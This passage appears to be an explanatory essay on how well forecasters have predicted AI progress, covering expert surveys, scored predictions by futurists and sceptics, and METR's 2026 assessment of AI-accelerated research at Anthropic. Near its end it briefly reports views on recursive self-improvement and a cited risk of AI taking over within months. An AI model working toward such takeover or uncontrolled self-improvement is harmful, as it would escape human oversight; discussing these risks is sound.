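LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Fewer than half came from computer science or industry. This mix suits questions about AI's effect on the economy, where an economist may know more than a programmer, but is much less suited to questions about training methods.

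Employees of the leading companies see unreleased models months before anyone else, but they chose their jobs partly because they believe in the goal, and many own shares. University researchers have fewer such incentives and less access. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). Karanam, a member of the team, interprets the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as showing that most researchers are not worried about AI as an existential threat.

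Background can affect forecasts even among experts with the same qualifications. Respondents to Grace's 2016 survey had published at the same conferences and read much the same papers, but those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Grace and her colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is a useful check for bias by characteristics such as seniority or country. This check cannot show whether people who find the subject exciting were more willing to answer. With a 15 percent response rate, a view held by 60 percent of respondents could in principle be held by anywhere from 9 to 94 percent of the people invited. The extremes are very unlikely, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the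 views of those who did not reply.

It is also unclear whether building AI makes people better at predicting its progress. Researchers know which methods work and what the next experiment will cost, but the date of AGI also depends on investment, chip supply, politics and ideas that nobody has had yet. Geoffrey Hinton was a leading expert on image recognition when he wrongly predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists. Sarma and colleagues think the most important weakness of expert surveys is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself.

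Accuracy on short-term questions does not show which group of forecasters to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that domain experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament were about equally accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the tests have to do with general intelligence.

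Critics have long charged that experts always place AGI 15 to 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues repeat the charge but note that it rests on limited data. Grace's surveys don't fit the pattern, since the predicted time until the tasks milestone fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. The RAND report finds similar movement in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, and argues that agreement between independent methods makes the evidence stronger. But the methods are not very independent, because researchers and bettors are impressed by the same model releases and read each other's forecasts.

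### What "expert consensus" can mean

Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet because many separate measurements and a well-tested theory support that conclusion. Surveys about AGI collect individual judgments about an invention that does not yet exist, with no comparable theory behind them. Those judgments differ enormously. In 2025 the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

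The experts agree about some things. Very few of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ruled out human-level AI, and the 2026 panel thinks it likely this century, so most of the polled experts disagree with sceptics who call the idea a fantasy. The surveys also contradict futurists who say that experts expect AGI by 2030, since no large survey of researchers has produced a median anywhere near that early. In early 2025, experts also broadly agreed that scaling alone would not be enough to reach AGI.

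Experts do not agree on when AGI will arrive. Their median estimate is 2050, but they also give a roughly one in five chance that it will arrive by 2039. A government that planned around the median would be ignoring that chance. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem with military planning, where officials prepare for a serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

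## How well each side has predicted

Surveys of what people expect from AI don't measure how often they are right. Futurists and sceptics have both been making predictions long enough that some can now be judged. Judging both sides by the same standard means asking whether each prediction had a deadline, whether it was specific enough to be proved wrong, and whether anyone other than the predictor checked the result.

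Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made his best-known forecast in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The forecast was clear enough to check, and by 1985 it had proved wrong. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, was vaguer in 1967, when he expected the field to have largely solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, but he was also wrong on any ordinary reading of "generation". In the late 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, discuss an earlier prediction from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought that ten scientists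 could make a significant advance in a single summer.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked at a much larger sample. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the even-odds year if the predictor gave one. The years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

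Armstrong and Sotala also tested two jokes about the field. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", people predict that AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. This seems unfair, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The other joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, has some basis, since 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

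The most quoted finding in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace, who runs the large surveys of AI researchers, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that this was a mistake caused by a badly constructed spreadsheet. Sotala agreed in a post with the same title (Sotala, 2016). Grace could find the error because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. The error doesn't affect the count of 34, which doesn't depend on who was an expert.

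Armstrong and Sotala explained the poor record partly by a lack of feedback. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody predicting human-level AI has had that kind of feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also thought people could predict the results of hard work and money much better than the arrival of a new idea. Their example of a problem that needed a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close to being solved because it was so old. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, fourteen years after they wrote this.

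### Kurzweil's disputed score

Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions and counted 127 as correct, including 12 that were "essentially correct", or off by a year or two. His admirers often repeat the resulting figure of 86 percent.

Others have scored Kurzweil's predictions much lower. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions about 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers rated 42 percent true or weakly true, and a separate group rated 30 percent that way. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, which one admirer had cited for the 86 percent figure, and put their accuracy at 7 percent.

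These judges used different lists, and they also had to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. A stricter judge would have marked the whole sentence false. This choice can change the score a lot. If every passage makes four independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, a judge who counts single claims will report that about 80 percent were true, while one who requires all four to be true will report about 41 percent.

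Vague wording also leaves room to grade a prediction generously. One reader of Armstrong's results complained that Kurzweil seemed to call a technology "common" as soon as it was on sale, even if it was expensive and few people had it. Kurzweil presumably gave himself the benefit of the doubt in such cases, which strangers had less reason to do.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair, because many of the predictions were bold for 1999, although nobody has worked out how a sensible guesser would have scored. Kurzweil's longer-range predictions did worse. Volunteers who later judged his predictions for 2019 marked about half of them plainly false, including several about convincing virtual reality.

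Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of assuming exponential growth everywhere and rounding facts up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year annually. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. By 2016 he expected annual gains to pass one year in 2029, and he now expects this around 2032. His date for human-level AI has not changed since 1999, so his record on medicine is a poor guide to his AI forecast.

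In 2002 Kurzweil also bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by his predicted date of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Three judges will each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the judges and seem at least as human as most of the three people.

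In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for five minutes, the length of questioning Alan Turing had imagined. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. The result does not settle Kurzweil's bet, which involves two-hour interviews and stays open until the end of 2029, but his side looks far better than it did in 2002.

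### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a stronger record over a shorter period. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the next five years. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He expected excitement about AI to build through 2023, when the leading models would cost more than $100 million to train. He foresaw the fight between the United States and China over chips, though he expected it in 2024 and it began in 2022. For 2025, he predicted that developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work for longer, in teams that check one another's work. For 2026, he expected useful AI assistants but no effect yet on economic growth. He also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots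 by then, an estimate that was too low.

In his story, Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that AI would make propaganda and censorship so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would use separate sets of software. He also expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but most of them ran late. He thought developers would produce AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

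Collier admires the essay and reviewed it with its author, Kokotajlo, so the review was not a strict test. Kokotajlo says some of his predictions lacked the numbers needed to judge them. Even so, he described the move from chatbots to agents in the right order and at about the right time, which very few people did in 2021.

*AI 2027* makes more numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace of each measure relative to the scenario and concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

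OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion that *AI 2027* predicted. Scores on a standard programming test were 74.5 percent in mid-2025, far below the predicted 85 percent. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 66 percent of the pace in the graph published with the scenario. But that graph contained an error, and growth was 104 percent of the pace in the model behind it.

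Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the result depends heavily on how they average the scores. Weighting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75 percent in their February figures. They preferred to average over categories, which made them look worse, and they published the data, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

The scenario puts superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after its publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would take 43 months and arrive in late 2028. Both dates are very close to the forecast, which many readers called science fiction. But the grades so far cover the period when AI gets steadily better at programming. The intelligence explosion, which critics find hardest to believe, does not start until 2027.

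### Brooks's "no earlier than"

Among the sceptics, Rodney Brooks has kept the most careful record. He ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robots and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are predictions that something will not happen before a given year.

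Brooks was right that self-driving cars would take much longer than their makers said. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for eighteen of them have passed, and none of those eighteen has come true.

One of Brooks's own predictions is harder to score. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, already runs something very similar in San Francisco. Brooks does not accept that he was wrong, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent these staff requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the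 city. He has a point about the technology, but most people in 2018 would have taken his prediction to mean that they could not order a taxi without a driver. He has added a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases, which might also suit some of Kurzweil's predictions.

His predictions about robots have held up more clearly. Brooks (2026) settled seven more predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, because he saw no chance that the events would happen before their dates. One was that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, before 2028. He had not seen a solid demonstration of even one. Another was that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. People called him a pessimist for that in 2018, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5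 percent.

Brooks also predicted that AI's "next big thing" would appear between 2023 and 2027 and grow out of already published research. Language models fit this description well, though he admits he had no idea it would be them.

His method favours him in one respect, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event comes early, and counts as correct even if it never comes. A person who expected slow progress in everything would score well on such a list unless something on it moved fast. The list has nothing about mathematics or programming, where AI has moved fastest.

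### Walsh, Marcus and Zitron

Toby Walsh guessed in his book that getting AlphaGo to play chess well would take "a significant human effort". A year later, according to the review in Communications of the ACM, its successor AlphaZero played a hundred games of chess against the champion program Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none. DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaZero no human games to learn from, so Walsh was wrong about how general the method was, though he could reply that they had worked hard on its design.

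Gary Marcus makes more dated predictions than most sceptics. Like Kurzweil, he graded himself, and he judged sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 correct. Several are matters of opinion, such as whether AI agents turned out to be reliable.

Marcus's bets are a better test. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, but Musk did not take it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepted a different bet in December 2024. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and AI must do at least one of those for Brundage to win, even if it does the other seven.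 In his review of 2025, Marcus thought AI had done four of the tasks at most, and possibly none. He is more likely to win, but mainly because the tasks are so hard. AI could fail to do eight of them and still transform most office work.

Ed Zitron, who expects the AI boom to end in a crash, has done much worse. Luu chose to assess him in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026) because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. The table shows how much those firms' revenue has grown since then.

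| Company | Growth in 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 18% |

Zitron gave no deadline when he said Meta was dying, so that might still be true in some sense, but his reason was wrong. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* sums up the audit as "one wrong prediction after another". The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) links to six times in two years when he announced that the bubble was about to burst, though it may still do so.

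Luu has judged a leading optimist and a leading sceptic, and he finds similar faults in both. In his study of futurists, those who predicted badly applied one big idea to every subject and never seriously examined their past mistakes. Those who predicted well knew their subject in depth and changed their methods when they were wrong.

### Superforecasters and the pace of AI

AI has also surprised superforecasters, who are supposed to avoid these faults. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, argued about them and revised them. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

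An event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such surprise proves little. But the errors have continued in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

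The heads of AI companies were the only group whose predictions were mostly too optimistic, though they were off by less than their critics assumed. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. Their record was far better than that of the car executives.

Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had expected progress to slow part of the way back to its pre-2024 pace, but it did not.

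Almost nobody predicted how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved the Millennium problem about the equations for fluid flow in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, about 28 years ahead of the researchers' median. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such rapid progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

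Todd is a futurist, and he chose which forecasts to compare, so a sceptic might suspect him of picking the flattering ones. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, helped to analyse a survey with fixed questions, in which 421 people predicted at the start of 2025 how the year would go. Most found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so the group was much more bullish than the general public.

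| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

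These enthusiasts' predictions of test scores were close, and more often too low than too high. Their predictions about money and public opinion were much further off, too high for one and too low for the other.

Some individuals made bolder forecasts that were wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such forecasts, includes one that AI would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025. It lists the actual best score as 37.2 percent.

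### Products, money and jobs

A good record of predicting test scores does not carry over to other kinds of prediction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models become more impressive at the rate the futurists predict but more useful at the rate the sceptics predict. The car executives and the makers of home robots fit his description. Collier similarly suggested to Kokotajlo that people who are right about software tend to underestimate how long anything physical takes. Kokotajlo called this a myth and pointed out that he had predicted neither robots nor self-driving cars. But he had been too optimistic about chip factories, and Brooks's scorecard mostly lists physical things that came late.

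Revenue doesn't fit Patel's description. The superforecasters Todd cites expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Customers who spend that much presumably find AI useful, though some may be experimenting.

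Investment has also exceeded predictions. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, notes that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner surprised many readers in 2024 by projecting $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Actual spending is on track for $650 to $700 billion.

The two camps have predicted AI's effect on the wider economy about equally well. Most forecasters, including Todd and Kokotajlo, expected no large effect by now, and they were right.

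AGI dates differ from the other predictions because only the failures can be scored so far. Simon's date has passed, and so has Musk's. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Shane Legg's estimate of a 50% chance by 2028 are still open. Any list of expired AGI forecasts will therefore contain only ones that were too optimistic, whether AGI is two years away or two hundred.

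### Who gets scored

Dylan Matthews, who wrote *The AI people have been right a lot*, was once a sceptic. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, as a journalist and complained in *Vox* that they were wasting their attention on a technology that did not exist. He had assumed that if AI was going to be so important, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks he was badly wrong and takes the same people's wild-sounding predictions much more seriously, though he still doubts some of them.

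Matthews has a good reason to trust them more, but he is looking back at a group that stands out because its predictions came true. He himself mentions another group, the Extropians, whose enthusiastic forecasts about future technology went badly wrong. If a thousand people each write a scenario with a one percent chance of looking impressive five years later, about ten of them will seem prescient. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay got so many details right that it probably owes more to skill than to luck, but readers would not be discussing it now if he had been wrong.

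Luu tried to avoid this problem by taking his futurists from a list on Wikipedia, but all of them had poor records. He then added some better predictors from memory, which he warns may have biased the comparison. One of those he added, the economist Bryan Caplan, has been right every time, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Marcus could build a similar record by betting each year that AGI will not arrive that year, because he would lose only the bet for the year it arrived.

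These records include few predictions by the most careful sceptics. Melanie Mitchell rarely gives dates, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main prediction covers decades. Zitron's failed predictions therefore do not count against these sceptics, just as Kurzweil's optimism about virtual reality does not count against Geoffrey Hinton.

### From test scores to superintelligence

People who disagree about superintelligence often agree about next year's models, so good short-term forecasts often aren't strong evidence about superintelligence. Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was once around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think test scores mean, so a correct forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath can't show which of them is right.

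Near-term results count against sceptics who named things AI would be unable to do. Anyone who doubted superintelligence because machines would never find original proofs can no longer give that reason. But predictions that a chip shortage will slow automated research, or that hospitals will adopt AI slowly, have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

Kokotajlo told Collier that his success with the 2021 essay should raise people's confidence in *AI 2027* by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The earlier essay covered the steps from programs that predict text to chatbots and then agents. *AI 2027* depends on several further steps, including new designs for AI systems, models that keep learning after their release, and an intelligence explosion. If he had an 80 percent chance of being right about each of five further steps, his chance of being right about all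 five would be only about a third.

AI slightly outscored human experts on the research problems in the 2025 survey, as the forecasters had expected. But these problems were tidy and gave quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code, many tasks at once and results that may take weeks to arrive. The gap between solving such problems and doing real research can therefore still be wide.

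## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was contributing to real AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Within two weeks of its publication, several well-known forecasters had moved their predicted dates for superhuman AI years earlier.

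Arvind Narayanan separates three claims that people often conflate: that AI automates research tasks, that this automation speeds up AI progress, and that the faster progress then feeds on itself until it becomes an intelligence explosion. Hardly anyone still disputes the first. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It is much harder to establish whether AI progress is faster as a result, and whether it will keep getting faster.

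### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

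METR judges overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace.

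METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

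Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks among the missing material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

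Readers therefore have to trust METR most on the most important claim, AI's share of the speed-up. METR took no payment and has contradicted Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. This record is a good reason to take the 80 percent figure seriously, although the figure is still a guess.

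### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, any speed-up has to come from software. Doubling the overall pace of progress would then require software to improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if it used to supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

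Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed today is ten times. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

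In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to twelve times. The polls match Cotra's estimate but are weak evidence for it, because staff answered by emoji, without much thought. METR gave the polls little weight, and had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

A randomised experiment is more reliable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two models released about four months apart. But the experiment used only one task, which gave instant feedback, and nobody worked without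 AI, so it cannot show how much AI helps in total.

### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A horizon of five hours describes how difficult the task is, but the model may finish it in minutes.

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about twice as often. The horizon was nearly five hours in December 2025, and at the faster pace it would reach a full working month around the middle of 2027.

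In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the test in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

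These results are directly relevant to self-improvement because AI research includes both kinds of work, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Because loss is on a logarithmic scale, this means that the models' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell by 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

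AI may not be the cause of the speed-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described the model that arrived in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the curve is steep because a backlog of research is clearing. This explanation fits the timing well and implies that progress should slow once the backlog is gone.

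A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve, notes that loss leaves out the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two indexes of ability show no break matching the one in OpenAI's data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing at greater length before they answer.

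### How forecasts swung

Timelines shortened in early 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared. They lengthened later that year as progress fell behind the scenario, and by November three of its authors had median dates for strong AGI in the 2030s. Timelines shortened again through 2026, most sharply after METR's assessment.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, a forecast that depends on this earlier step. Later that month, Croxton reported a revision by the forecasting group Sentinel. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already explained his change of mind in *The avalanche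 that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

| Forecaster | Earlier in 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI in 2031 | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues used METR's two numbers to calculate AI's contribution. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the change, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8). *AI 2027* had forecast that speedup for five months later. The group then projected several trends. Staff reports of their own productivity pointed to a superhuman researcher in mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated pointed to late 2027. The group's full model, restricted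 to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

These methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from one company, and the full model relies directly on METR's guess. Under that model, the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November had been less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Such a speed-up now seems to have happened, which may mean that the model is wrong, the measurement is wrong, or both. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be smaller still. The forecasters focused on possible errors in their model. Their forecasts would have changed less if they had given more weight to possible errors in the measurement.

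Some people who take the danger just as seriously changed their views less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people are overreacting, though he thinks most of them should have changed their minds months earlier. He reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, sees a risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months.

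Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both men consider the gap between their probabilities fairly small, and in practice it is, because even a 20 percent chance of such an event within about two years would justify most of the same precautions.

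### Other explanations for the speed-up

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he observes that METR ruled out computing power for training as the main cause but said nothing similar about computing power for experiments. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

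software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

If Anthropic had twice the computing power for experiments that it would have had under the old trend, software would improve about 37 percent faster. Since software is only one source of progress, overall progress would be about 24 percent faster, even without any help from AI.

When researchers become more productive, a sensible company buys them more chips, because ideas are of little use until they are tested. Tadepalli thinks something like this must have happened at Anthropic. After allowing for it, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

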